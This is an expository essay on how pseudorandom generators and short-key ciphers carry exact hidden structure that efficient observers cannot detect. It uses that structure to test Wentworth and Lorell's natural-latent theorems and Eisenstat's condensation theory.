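# Pseudorandomness and encryption as real structure that bounded observers cannot see

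## Natural latents and observers with limited computing power

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks like the result of fair coin flips. Suppose one such program turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Anyone who has the seed can quickly reproduce the whole string. Someone who has only the program and the output could in principle try all 2^128 seeds until one reproduces it, but a billion machines, each testing a trillion seeds a second, would need about eleven billion years to try them all. If the generator is as good as its designers believe, no other method is much faster, and an observer who has to finish in any reasonable time cannot tell the string from a million coin flips.

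So the string has an exact description thousands of times shorter than itself, and nobody can find that description by examining the string. Data has hidden structure, in this sense, when it has an exact short description that the observers in question cannot find. Hidden structure is a problem for redundancy-based accounts of concepts, which try to distinguish natural summaries of a system from those that merely reflect the habits of whoever does the summarising. Roughly, they hold that a natural summary consists of the information that many separate parts of the system each contain. For example, temperature is a natural summary of a gas in a box because a thermometer gives the same reading in every corner.

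Whether each half of the million-bit string contains the seed depends on the definition of "contain". In the redundancy-based accounts, the definition does not consider how much computation is needed to recover the seed, and under that definition each half contains it.

### Entropy

The definitions come from information theory. The entropy of a variable, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to write down its value with the best possible code. If the value x has probability p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which gives one bit for a fair coin and about 5.6 bits for a fair fifty-sided die. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X needs to write down Y. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

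*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen independently from the topic's two words, which are "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. Any one word has two bits of entropy, because all four words are equally likely. The three words together have only four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice within it. Someone who has seen the first word needs one more bit to write down the second and none to write down the topic, since a word like "saw" can only have come from tools.

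### The two conditions

John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when two agents with different internal concepts can translate between those concepts. The agents might be people from different cultures, scientists with an old theory and a new one, or humans and AI systems. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they start with a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent variable L, which is a variable that a model posits to explain the observations. They impose two conditions.

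- Mediation: the parts are statistically independent given L. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ | L) is the product of the separate P(Xᵢ | L). Whatever the parts have in common goes through L.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines L. There are functions f₁, …, fₙ with L = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i, which is the same as H(L|Xᵢ) = 0.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The topic in Kirchner's example is an exact natural latent, because every word reveals the topic and, once the topic is known, the first word doesn't help predict the second.

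The conditions rarely hold exactly outside toy examples, so Wentworth and Lorell allow some error ε. Redundancy then requires only that H(L|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part. Mediation requires that a Kullback–Leibler divergence be at most ε. Here, the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the parts as if L made them fully independent.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a die of unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, so mediation holds. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy fails if each roll counts as a part. But if the first five hundred of a thousand rolls are one part and the last five hundred are the other, either half yields nearly the same estimate of the bias. The bias, to a suitable precision, is then an approximate natural latent. Whether a variable is a natural latent can therefore depend on how one divides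 the system into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on the division.

Their other standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any one chunk of gas that is small compared with the container but large compared with a molecule gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent given the temperature, which they say is "due to chaos". This step needs care because chaotic motion can scramble information without destroying it.

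### What the theorems guarantee

The first of the two main results, which Wentworth and Lorell call "mediator determines redund", concerns two variables over the same parts. If L satisfies mediation and L′ satisfies redundancy, then L determines L′.

When there are two parts, X₁ and X₂, redundancy means that L′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both are equal to L′, L′ is independent of itself given L. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, so L determines L′.

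The theorem also holds when its conditions are only approximately met. If mediation holds to within ε₁ and redundancy to within ε₂, then L leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about L′. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, and mediation by the bias is exact, so by the theorem the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

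A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so by the theorem every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest variable that accounts for what the parts share and the largest that can be read off any single part. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, and in that sense a system has at most one.

The second result is the guaranteed-translation theorem. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Their models assign the same probability to every possible pair of observations, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" direction follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. Mediation holds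 trivially, because nothing about X₁ remains to correlate with X₂ once X₁ is given. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

### "Determines" and "can work out"

Here, "determines" means that a function exists, and a function is any pairing of inputs with outputs. For example, a table could list each half-million-bit string that the generator can produce beside the seed that produces it. That table is a function, and it would make H(seed | half) zero or very nearly so, although it has more rows than anyone could ever write and nobody knows a feasible way to compute the entry for a given row. Wentworth and Lorell's agents are Bayesian reasoners whose probabilities already account for everything that follows from what they know, so they can use any function that exists. Wentworth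 and Lorell grant that real agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and claim translatability only "in principle".

The premise that Alice and Bob share a distribution over the observables is just as demanding. An observer who thinks the million-bit string came from coin flips gives every string of that length the same tiny probability. Someone who knows which generator produced it, but not the seed, gives nonzero probability to at most 2^128 strings. These distributions are very different, so the translation theorem does not apply to two people who hold them, even if neither has the computing power to run an experiment that would show which of them is right.

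Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from a 2025 paper, also looks for the latent variables on which different minds should converge, and like Wentworth and Lorell's work it leaves out how much computation is needed. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with notebooks behind an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it bears on, a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags match a visitor's questions, and a good filing system keeps the fetched pile small. In Kirchner's example, the best system puts the topic in a notebook tagged with all three words, so the clerk reads three bits for a visitor who asks about two words. Without a shared notebook the clerk reads four, because the topic is read twice. Eisenstat proved that two filing systems which both come close to the best possible score must contain roughly corresponding information. Gillen and Chiang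 (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that any natural latent yields a condensation with at most double the error, and that under some conditions a condensation yields a natural latent. The size of a notebook is an entropy in one version of the theory and the length of a string or program in the other. Neither version counts the time the clerk spends decoding, and Demski lists among the theory's limitations that it "completely ignores computational cost".

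The version with programs uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, with no limit on running time. It is a property of a single string, unlike entropy, which is a property of a probability distribution. The two measures agree for the million-bit string. If the seed is random, the string's entropy is at most 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code. A million real coin flips would have close to a million bits of entropy, and their Kolmogorov complexity would almost always be close to a million bits too.

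### Bounded observers

*Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) compares these two measures with a third way of thinking about randomness. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, treated randomness as a lack of information, while Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin treated it as a lack of structure. On either view, a deterministic program can never turn a short seed into a long random string. Complexity theorists instead define randomness relative to what an observer can compute. They count a string as random enough if no efficient procedure can tell its source from coin flips.

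"Efficient" usually means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A bounded observer is one limited to computations that finish in feasible time, and polynomial time is the usual model of that limit. Two families of distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from both with almost the same probability. Precisely, for every polynomial-time test D, which may flip coins of its own, and for every positive polynomial p,

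|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| < 1/p(n)

for all large enough n. A pseudorandom generator is then an efficient deterministic function whose output is longer than its seed and computationally indistinguishable from a uniformly random string of the same length. The test may run for much longer than the generator did, so long as its running time stays polynomial. Goldreich warns that many programs sold under the name of random number generators do not meet this definition and have merely passed a few particular statistical tests.

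The definition covers only what happens as n grows, so it doesn't apply to a seed of exactly 128 bits. A fixed size needs a definition with specific numerical bounds. University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of lecture notes, calls two distributions ε-indistinguishable by size-S circuits if no circuit of size at most S accepts them with probabilities that differ by ε or more. Any claim about a real generator refers to particular values of ε and S.

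An observer with unlimited computing time could distinguish the generator's output from coin flips by running the generator on every seed and accepting a string only if some seed produces it. This test always accepts the generator's output, but it accepts a million coin flips with a probability below 2^−999,872. The two distributions are therefore almost as far apart as possible.

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. The best-known candidates are based on factoring, discrete logarithms and certain lattice problems, and a large enough quantum computer would break the first two. No candidate has been proven one-way. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way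 Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography, and *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) still treats this kind of hardness as conjecture. Any claim that a given seed is infeasible to recover therefore depends on an unproven hardness assumption.

Liu and Pass also tie the conjecture directly to short descriptions. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that for some polynomial p every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, once n is large enough. This is partly because a generator's outputs all have short descriptions and random strings almost never do, so an efficient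 algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly could tell them apart. Algorithms that sometimes err are harder to rule out, because the generator's outputs are a vanishing fraction of all strings, and an algorithm could be wrong on every one of them yet right nearly everywhere else. Liu and Pass solved this problem with a special generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's entropy. Its outputs are spread over so many strings that an algorithm that rarely errs on random strings must still be right on a noticeable share of the outputs, which is enough to distinguish the generator from a random source.

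*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient process produces data that no efficient algorithm can, on average, compress to nearly its shortest possible length. If one-way functions do exist, as conjectured, ordinary computations can produce structure that is hidden from efficient algorithms.

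### Four questions for each case

Whether a given seed, key or physical quantity is a counterexample to the redundancy-based accounts depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does a short exact description exist? A good approximation is not enough, and neither is a suspicion that some rule must lie behind the data.

2. Does each separate part fix it? If two generators with unrelated seeds each printed half of a string, the pair of seeds would describe the whole, but neither half would determine the pair. The description would be short and exact and still fail redundancy.

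3. Is it hidden by lack of computing time, or by lack of data, precision or control? Goldreich has a thought experiment that separates these. Alice flips a coin and Bob must call it before it lands. If he calls while it spins and has no accurate record of its motion, he is right half the time, for want of data. Give him instruments that record the motion perfectly but no way to process the readings before the coin lands, and he is still right half the time, now for want of computing. Connect the instruments to a powerful enough computer and he may do much better. Only the Bob with perfect readings and no time to use them resembles the observer of a pseudorandom string, who has all the data and cannot use it.

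4. Did anyone design it? Cryptographers build generators so that the seed will be hard to find. If hidden structure appeared only where somebody had put it, a theory of natural summaries could perhaps treat it as a curiosity of engineering. That defence fails if arithmetic or physics produces the same thing unprompted.

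## Two blocks from one pseudorandom generator

Many programs generate random numbers in numbered blocks, and two blocks are enough for a counterexample. JAX, a Python library for numerical computing and machine learning, computes block i by applying a scrambling function called Threefry to a key and the number i. Each block depends only on the key and its own number, so many processors can compute different blocks at once. Threefry is derived from a cipher, and each block is in effect the number i encrypted under the key.

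JAX needs speed and reproducible results rather than secrecy. Threefry uses weaker and faster versions of cryptographic functions, according to *ThreeFry Counter-based RNG*, the manual page for another implementation. JAX's variant takes a key of only two 32-bit words. This example keeps JAX's layout but assumes a stronger function, F, which takes a 128-bit seed s and a number i and returns a 1,024-bit block, Fₛ(i). Coin flips determine the seed, and the system has two parts, X₁ = Fₛ(1) and X₂ = Fₛ(2).

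"Stronger" means that F's blocks are computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. Gottesman's cryptography course *CMSC/Math 456* (2025) presents this as a game. Eve, the eavesdropper, knows the generator's code but not the seed, and has to guess whether a string came from the generator or from coin flips. Her distinguishing advantage is the difference between the probability that her test D accepts a string from the generator and the probability that it accepts a string of coin flips. The advantage ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for a perfect test. F is secure if every feasible D has a negligible advantage.

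Gottesman shows the class a generator that fails. It starts from a random four-bit number, repeatedly replaces x by 13x + 11 modulo 16, and writes each result in binary. Fifty bits of its output look random. But 13 and 11 are both odd, so the numbers alternate between odd and even, and every fourth bit alternates between 0 and 1. A test for that pattern always accepts the generator's output but accepts only 2 in 4,096 random strings of the same length, so its advantage is above 0.999.

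### From one extra bit to many

In his lecture notes *Pseudorandomness*, Barak starts with a generator that turns n random bits into n + 1 pseudorandom bits, and runs it repeatedly to get longer outputs. The seed is the first state. Each step feeds the current state to the generator, keeps n of the resulting bits as the new state, and outputs the remaining bit, so t steps produce t bits.

Barak uses a hybrid argument to show that repetition doesn't introduce a pattern that the small generator lacked. The argument defines a series of mixtures, from H₀, the generator's real output, to Hₜ, which is all coin flips. In Hᵢ, the first i bits are coin flips and the machine produces the rest, starting from a fresh random state. Suppose Eve can distinguish H₀ from Hₜ with advantage ε. The gap between the two ends is at most the sum of the t gaps between neighbours, so she must distinguish some neighbouring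 pair, Hᵢ and Hᵢ₊₁, with advantage at least ε/t.

Those two mixtures differ only in step i + 1, where the small generator supplies the state and printed bit in Hᵢ and coin flips supply them in Hᵢ₊₁. An attacker can therefore use Eve to test whether a string of n + 1 bits came from the small generator or from coin flips. The attacker treats the string as the state and printed bit of step i + 1, puts i coin flips in front of the printed bit, runs the machine from that state to get the remaining bits, and shows Eve the result. Eve sees a sample of Hᵢ if the string came from the small generator and a sample of Hᵢ₊₁ if it came from coin flips. The attacker therefore distinguishes the two sources with the same advantage that Eve has in distinguishing the two mixtures.

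So if no feasible test beats the small generator by more than 2^−60, none beats 2,048 bits of the stretched output by more than 2,048 × 2^−60 = 2^−49. (The attack also has to run the machine, so the time limit becomes slightly tighter.)

A function like F, which computes block i directly, can be built from a generator that doubles the length of its input. The generator turns one key into two, then each of those into two more, forming a tree. The binary digits of i give a path down this tree to a separate key for each i. Another hybrid argument shows that a bounded observer cannot tell these keys from random ones. JAX similarly splits one key into two when separate parts of a program need their own random numbers.

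The chained machine would also serve as a counterexample, but its natural latent would be the state at the halfway point instead of the seed. Different states sometimes lead to the same next state, so after 1,024 steps from a 128-bit seed, a typical machine has lost about ten bits of information about where it started. The second half of its output therefore determines the halfway state but leaves the seed slightly uncertain. F avoids this loss because every block comes directly from s.

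### The seed as a natural latent

Mediation holds exactly. Given s, each block has only one possible value, and constants are independent of each other.

Redundancy holds if no two seeds produce the same block. There are about 2^255 pairs of seeds. If F behaves like a randomly chosen function, each pair produces the same first block with probability 2^−1024, so the expected number of colliding pairs is about 2^255 × 2^−1024 = 2^−769. Almost certainly no pair collides, in which case X₁ determines s. The same calculation applies to X₂. Averaged over all the functions F might have been, a single block leaves about 2^−896 bits of uncertainty about the seed, compared with 0.058 bits in Wentworth and Lorell's coin example.

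The seed is therefore a natural latent, and by their theorem any other natural latent over these two blocks contains the same information. A secure generator could ignore part of its seed, and then only the part it uses would be the natural latent.

In this example, nothing random remains once the seed s is known, whereas a gas still has plenty of random detail once its temperature is known. Adding a thousand fresh coin flips to each block removes this difference. Given s, the two blocks are then random and independent, and each still determines s.

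How the output is divided matters more. If each of the 2,048 bits counted as a separate part, no part could carry more than one bit of information about the seed, and redundancy would fail. Each block has to be at least about as long as the seed. A 128-bit block leaves about 0.83 bits of uncertainty about the seed on average, and a 256-bit block leaves practically none.

The blocks share 128 bits of information, because either one determines the other, but a bounded observer cannot detect this. Every feasible test gives the same results on them as on 2,048 unrelated coin flips. Compression is one such test. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, points out that gzip essentially never shrinks a million coin flips by more than one per cent. It must therefore almost always fail to shrink a secure generator's output by that much, because otherwise it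 could be used to tell that output from coin flips.

### Searching for the seed

A program of a few lines can recover the seed from either block by running F on every seed until the output matches that block. It may need 2^128 runs of F (about 3.4 × 10^38), the same eleven-billion-year search as before.

Each bit removed from the seed halves the number of seeds to try. A single machine that tests a trillion seeds a second could try all 40-bit seeds in about a second and all 64-bit seeds, the size JAX uses, in about seven months.

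This method finds any description that is short enough and runs fast enough. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so running each one for up to t steps takes at most 2^(k+1) × t steps in total. The search finds every description of the data that is at most k bits long and finishes within t steps. For programs of up to 30 bits and a million steps each, that is about two thousand trillion steps, or about half an hour at a trillion steps a second.

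Such a search can miss hidden structure in two ways. The structure's description may be too long to guess, though still much shorter than the data, like a 128-bit seed. Or the description may be very short but take too long to run. Kolmogorov complexity counts slow programs too, and it is uncomputable because there is no general way to know how long to wait for a program to finish. Pseudorandom generators hide their structure in the first way, since anyone who knows the seed can produce the output in almost no time.

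The seed search also assumes that the observer knows F. An observer who doesn't would have to search over programs as well, though in practice a list of popular generators might be enough.

### Agreement and bets

By the guaranteed-translation theorem, if Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of observations, then Alice's natural latent is a function of any mediator Bob uses. Suppose Alice knows that F produced the two blocks but doesn't know the seed, while Bob thinks they came from coin flips.

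The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart their distributions are. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with the code that would be best for Q. Alice gives probability 2^−128 to each of 2^128 possible pairs of blocks. Bob gives probability 2^−2048 to those pairs and to every other pair. The ratio is 2^1920 for every pair that Alice considers possible, so the divergence of her distribution from his is 1,920 bits. In the other direction it is infinite, because Alice rules out nearly everything that Bob considers possible.

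A small disagreement would matter little. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the parts are independent given some latent in one distribution, they are nearly independent given that latent in any similar distribution, with an error no greater than the divergence between the two. Here the bound is 1,920 bits, which guarantees nothing because the blocks share only 128 bits. The premise of agreement therefore fails, as it did for the million-bit string.

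So the seed does not refute the theorem, but it does raise a problem with checking the theorem's premise. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post about the uses of the theorem, describes agreement in practical terms, as Alice and Bob finding that their odds are roughly the same whenever they try to turn a prediction into a bet. For agents with unlimited computing power, that description matches the formal premise well, because they could bet on whether the two blocks belong to the set of 2^128 possible outputs. For a ticket that pays a dollar if they do, Alice would give a dollar and Bob would give 2^−1920 dollars.

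Bounded agents cannot settle that bet. They can only bet on a test D that they can run, using a ticket that pays a dollar if D outputs 1. To price the ticket, Alice draws a million random seeds, runs D on F's output for each, and counts how often D outputs 1. Bob does the same with coin flips in place of F's output. Each price is accurate to about a twentieth of a cent. Apart from that sampling error, the difference between the prices is exactly D's distinguishing advantage, which is negligible for every D they can run if F is secure.

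Seeing X₁ before she bets on X₂ doesn't help Alice. Barak notes that a source is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones with probability noticeably above one half. Alice's model implies that X₁ determines all 1,024 bits of X₂, yet she can't profitably bet on any of them.

Their prices do differ in relative terms for some very unlikely outcomes. Alice can choose a seed, compute its two blocks, and offer a bet that exactly those blocks will appear. She puts the chance at 1 in 2^128, and Bob puts it at 1 in 2^2048. But a bet that pays a dollar is worth less than 10^−38 dollars to either of them, and no feasible number of such bets would show who was right.

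Alice and Bob therefore agree on every bet they can compute, to any precision they could detect, but only Alice's model contains the seed. In Bob's model the blocks are independent, so his natural latent is a constant, and no function can turn a constant into the seed. If someone published the seed, they could find out who is right by running F once per block. But the theorem requires them to agree only about the two blocks, and a bet on such an announcement would be about something else.

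If Dana holds the seed, she can predict every bit. By staking all her money each time at even odds, she turns one dollar into more than a million in twenty bets. Alice and Bob would quickly see that her odds differ from theirs. In Dana's model, nothing about the blocks is uncertain, so the mutual information between them is zero. The seed is an informative natural latent only for Alice, who knows the generator but not the seed.

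| | Bob | Alice | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes or knows | coin flips | F, unknown seed | F and the seed |
| Entropy of the two blocks | 2,048 bits | 128 bits | 0 bits |
| Information the blocks share | 0 bits | 128 bits | 0 bits |
| Natural latent | a constant | the seed | a constant |
| Best feasible chance of calling the next bit | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | 1 |

The difference between the formal premise and the betting description affects one of the uses proposed in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. In the post's example, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob's model is a neural network trained until its predictions match hers. If a researcher finds activations in the network that make two batches of rolls independent, those activations must encode the die's bias. If the rolls were replaced with blocks from F, a network trained on many pairs of blocks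 would learn to give even odds on each bit, and its odds would match Alice's on every bet that anyone could run. Activations that make the blocks independent would be easy to find, because the blocks are already independent in the network's model and even a constant would work. A researcher who checked agreement by comparing odds would wrongly conclude that those activations encode the seed.

Wentworth and Lorell also expect many kinds of optimised systems to use natural latents, partly because a system that predicts some observations from others, with limited bandwidth at some point in the process, will tend to pass on the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction. The seed would suit this purpose well, because its 128 bits are enough to reproduce all of X₂. But a bandwidth limit restricts only how many bits the system passes on, and no feasible system could work out which 128 bits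 to send.

### The version with programs

The version of natural latents based on Kolmogorov complexity also picks out the seed. This version comes from *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a post about how a customer can point at an unfamiliar drink, ask the bartender for "one of those", and get what they expected. The customer and bartender are idealised reasoners. A Solomonoff inductor considers every program that could have produced its data, gives shorter programs more weight, and has unlimited computing power.

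The post divides the description of each object xᵢ into a shared string Λ and a private string φᵢ, which holds details specific to that object. A fixed machine computes xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. Mediation requires that Λ and all the private strings together be close to the shortest description of all the objects. Redundancy requires that, for each object, Λ and its own φᵢ be close to the shortest description of that object. If one string satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, a short program computes the second from the first. So if two strings each satisfy both conditions, short programs can compute each from the other. In the story, the customer and the bartender can each find such a string for a type of drink, and the two strings will be equivalent.

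For the two blocks, let the machine have F's code, let Λ be the seed, and let φᵢ be the number i. Together the two blocks have a description of about 130 bits. Few seeds allow a much shorter one, because there are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits and different seeds produce different blocks. Such programs can therefore describe the output of at most about one seed in a thousand. The same count applies to each block by itself, so s satisfies both conditions to within a few bits for nearly all seeds. The definition doesn't limit how long the short programs may run, so trying every seed is allowed.

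Λ has to include F's code unless the machine already has it. The post lets the inductors rely on background knowledge that each expects the other to share, which could include the code. Barak prints RC4, an old generator that is no longer considered secure, in five short lines of Python, but even that is about a thousand bits of text. With 1,024-bit blocks, writing a block out in full might be just as short. With million-bit blocks, including the code would shorten the description, and the natural latent would be the code and the seed together.

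A reviewer commented that the post lacks rigorous examples and suggested running a chosen program Λ on random strings φᵢ, in which case Λ should be a natural latent of the outputs with high probability. The seeded generator is a similar construction in which φᵢ is a counter, and for it the counting argument shows that the conditions hold. The reviewer also asked whether the results carry over to efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity.

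Simply adding a time limit would break the proof, which relies on a chain rule. Under this rule, the length of the shortest description of two strings together is the length for the first plus the length for the second given the first. The total must be the same in either order, apart from small terms. But Longpré and Mocas showed that this symmetry fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity if one-way functions exist, as *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts.

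The seed shows how it fails. Suppose that programs have time to test 2^40 seeds, that F's code is known, and that trial and error is the best attack. Describing s takes 128 bits, and describing X₁ then takes almost none, because F quickly computes it from s. If X₁ is described first, it takes about 128 bits, and a program that has to recover s from X₁ in time still needs about 88 more, such as the first 88 bits of the seed, to leave only 40 to search for. The total is about 128 bits in one order and 216 in the other. Any definition that takes computing time into account has to allow for this asymmetry.

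### The unproved assumption

A secure F can exist only if one-way functions do. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, so secure generators and functions like F also exist under exactly that condition. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant. To prove that the hardness of Kᵗ implies one-way functions exist, Liu and Pass construct one.

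The function f takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could compute Kᵗ for a random string z by trying to invert f on the pair (ℓ, z) for each possible ℓ. The smallest ℓ that worked would be the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps.

The strings f prints are not uniformly random, so a method that inverts f on most of f's outputs might do badly on random strings. Liu and Pass show that the method's failure rate on random strings is at most about n times its failure rate on f's outputs. This holds because a shortest program for an n-bit string has at most n + c bits for some constant c, so a random input to f selects that program often enough for f to print each string at least some constant times 1/n as often as coin flips would produce it. If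 Kᵗ is mildly hard, every efficient inverter must therefore fail at least a small fraction of the time, and a standard technique turns such a weakly one-way function into a fully one-way one.

According to Liu and Pass, any efficient algorithm that approximates Kᵗ to within d log n slightly more often than a trivial algorithm does could be used to break one-way functions. The trivial algorithm answers "n" for every n-bit string. Most of these strings have no description much shorter than n bits, so the answer is within d log n of the truth for all but about 1 in n^d of them.

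They also recall an earlier result by Impagliazzo and Levin about prediction. The task is to take the first part of an efficient program's random output and continue it with the correct probabilities. One-way functions exist if and only if no efficient method can do this for every efficient program. Alice faces this task when she sees X₁ and tries to produce X₂.

As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. If P equalled NP, a matching seed would be quick to find, because a proposed seed is quick to check. Gottesman points out that a proof that pseudorandom generators exist would therefore show that P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971, as Maier noted on 25 November in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas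 and No Answer Yet* (2026). Proving that P ≠ NP would not automatically prove that one-way functions exist, because problems can be hard in the worst case and still easy on typical inputs.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. The estimate had dropped from 97 to 95 per cent when the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which certain satisfiability problems take exponential time. The refutation doesn't rule out pseudorandom generators, because they only have to resist polynomial-time tests, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than any polynomial.

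Some candidates for hard problems now look weaker. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for the structured lattice problems behind some of the newer encryption standards. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, only somewhat slower than polynomial, though it seems impractical even for a large quantum computer. F could instead be a cipher-like scrambling function, which doesn't depend on lattices. According to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption algorithm by 28 November. The usual axioms of mathematics may also be unable to settle some of these conjectures. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* discusses whether complexity theory needs new axioms, but leaves the question open.

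## Ciphertexts made with one key

A cipher usually protects many messages with one short key, so the key could play the same role for a set of ciphertexts as the seed did for the two blocks of F. Whether it does depends on the length of the key and the nature of the messages.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad encrypts an ℓ-bit message m with a key k made of ℓ coin flips. The ciphertext is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 0 in each position where two strings agree and 1 where they differ. XORing c with k gives back m. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one key turns the first into the second, so each message produces each ciphertext with probability 2^−ℓ. The ciphertext is therefore independent of the message, a property Claude Shannon called perfect secrecy.

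Two messages encrypted with separate pads give independent ciphertexts, even if the messages are identical. The only natural latent over them is a constant. The pads don't provide a short description either, since they are as long as the messages. A redundancy-based account correctly implies that the ciphertexts share no structure, since even unlimited computing time would not reveal any.

Heninger (2026) tells students in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that a one-time pad is perfectly secret only if the key is uniformly random, is at least as long as the message and encrypts only one message. If someone encrypts two messages with the same key, XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, where anyone can see whatever pattern remains.

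### Fewer keys than messages

Shannon also proved that no cipher with fewer keys than messages can be perfectly secret. Heninger's proof starts by encrypting any message m₀ with any key to get a ciphertext c₀. Decrypting c₀ with every key gives at most one message per key, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some message m₁ never appears. No key encrypts m₁ as c₀, because decrypting c₀ with that key would have given m₁. So c₀ can occur if the message is m₀ but not if it is m₁, and anyone who sees c₀ can rule out m₁.

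With a 128-bit key and 1,000-bit messages, a ciphertext is compatible with at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible messages, or one in 2^872. Every cipher that uses a short key on long messages leaves this kind of statistical dependence between message and ciphertext, which stays hidden only if detecting it takes too much computation.

People want to encrypt gigabytes with keys of 128 or 256 bits. Ciphertexts made with such short keys carry information about the message, so cryptographers settle for hiding that information from efficient adversaries. In the usual definition, an adversary chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which. The cipher is secure if no efficient adversary is right noticeably more than half the time. Replacing a one-time pad with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator meets this definition. Heninger puts the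 combined speed of the world's Bitcoin miners at 1.1 × 10^21 hashes a second, about as fast as the billion imaginary machines that searched for a seed, so the miners would have just as little hope of trying every 128-bit key.

### Unicity distance

Shannon's theorem is about the link between a ciphertext and its message. A ciphertext alone may or may not determine the key. Suppose a cipher shifts each letter by amounts set by a five-letter key, and the ciphertext is WNAIW. One key decrypts it to RIVER, another decrypts it to WATER, and every other five-letter string also has a key that produces it. The ciphertext therefore gives no reason to prefer one five-letter English word to another.

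A longer message leaves less freedom, because most strings of letters are not English. A letter chosen at random from 26 has 4.7 bits of entropy, while a letter of ordinary English text adds only about 1.5 bits to what came before. Cryptographers call the difference, 3.2 bits per letter, the redundancy of English. (It is a different idea from the redundancy condition on latents.) Of the 2^4.7n strings of n letters, only about 2^1.5n are plausible English. If decrypting with a wrong key gives essentially random letters, the result reads as English with probability 2^−3.2n. The expected number of wrong 128-bit keys that give English is therefore

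2^128 × 2^−3.2n = 2^(128 − 3.2n).

With a 128-bit key and 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, the expected number of wrong keys that decrypt a ciphertext to meaningful text is 2^64 for 20 letters, one for 40 letters, and 2^−32 for 50 letters. The unicity distance is the length at which this number falls to about one, here 128/3.2 = 40 letters.

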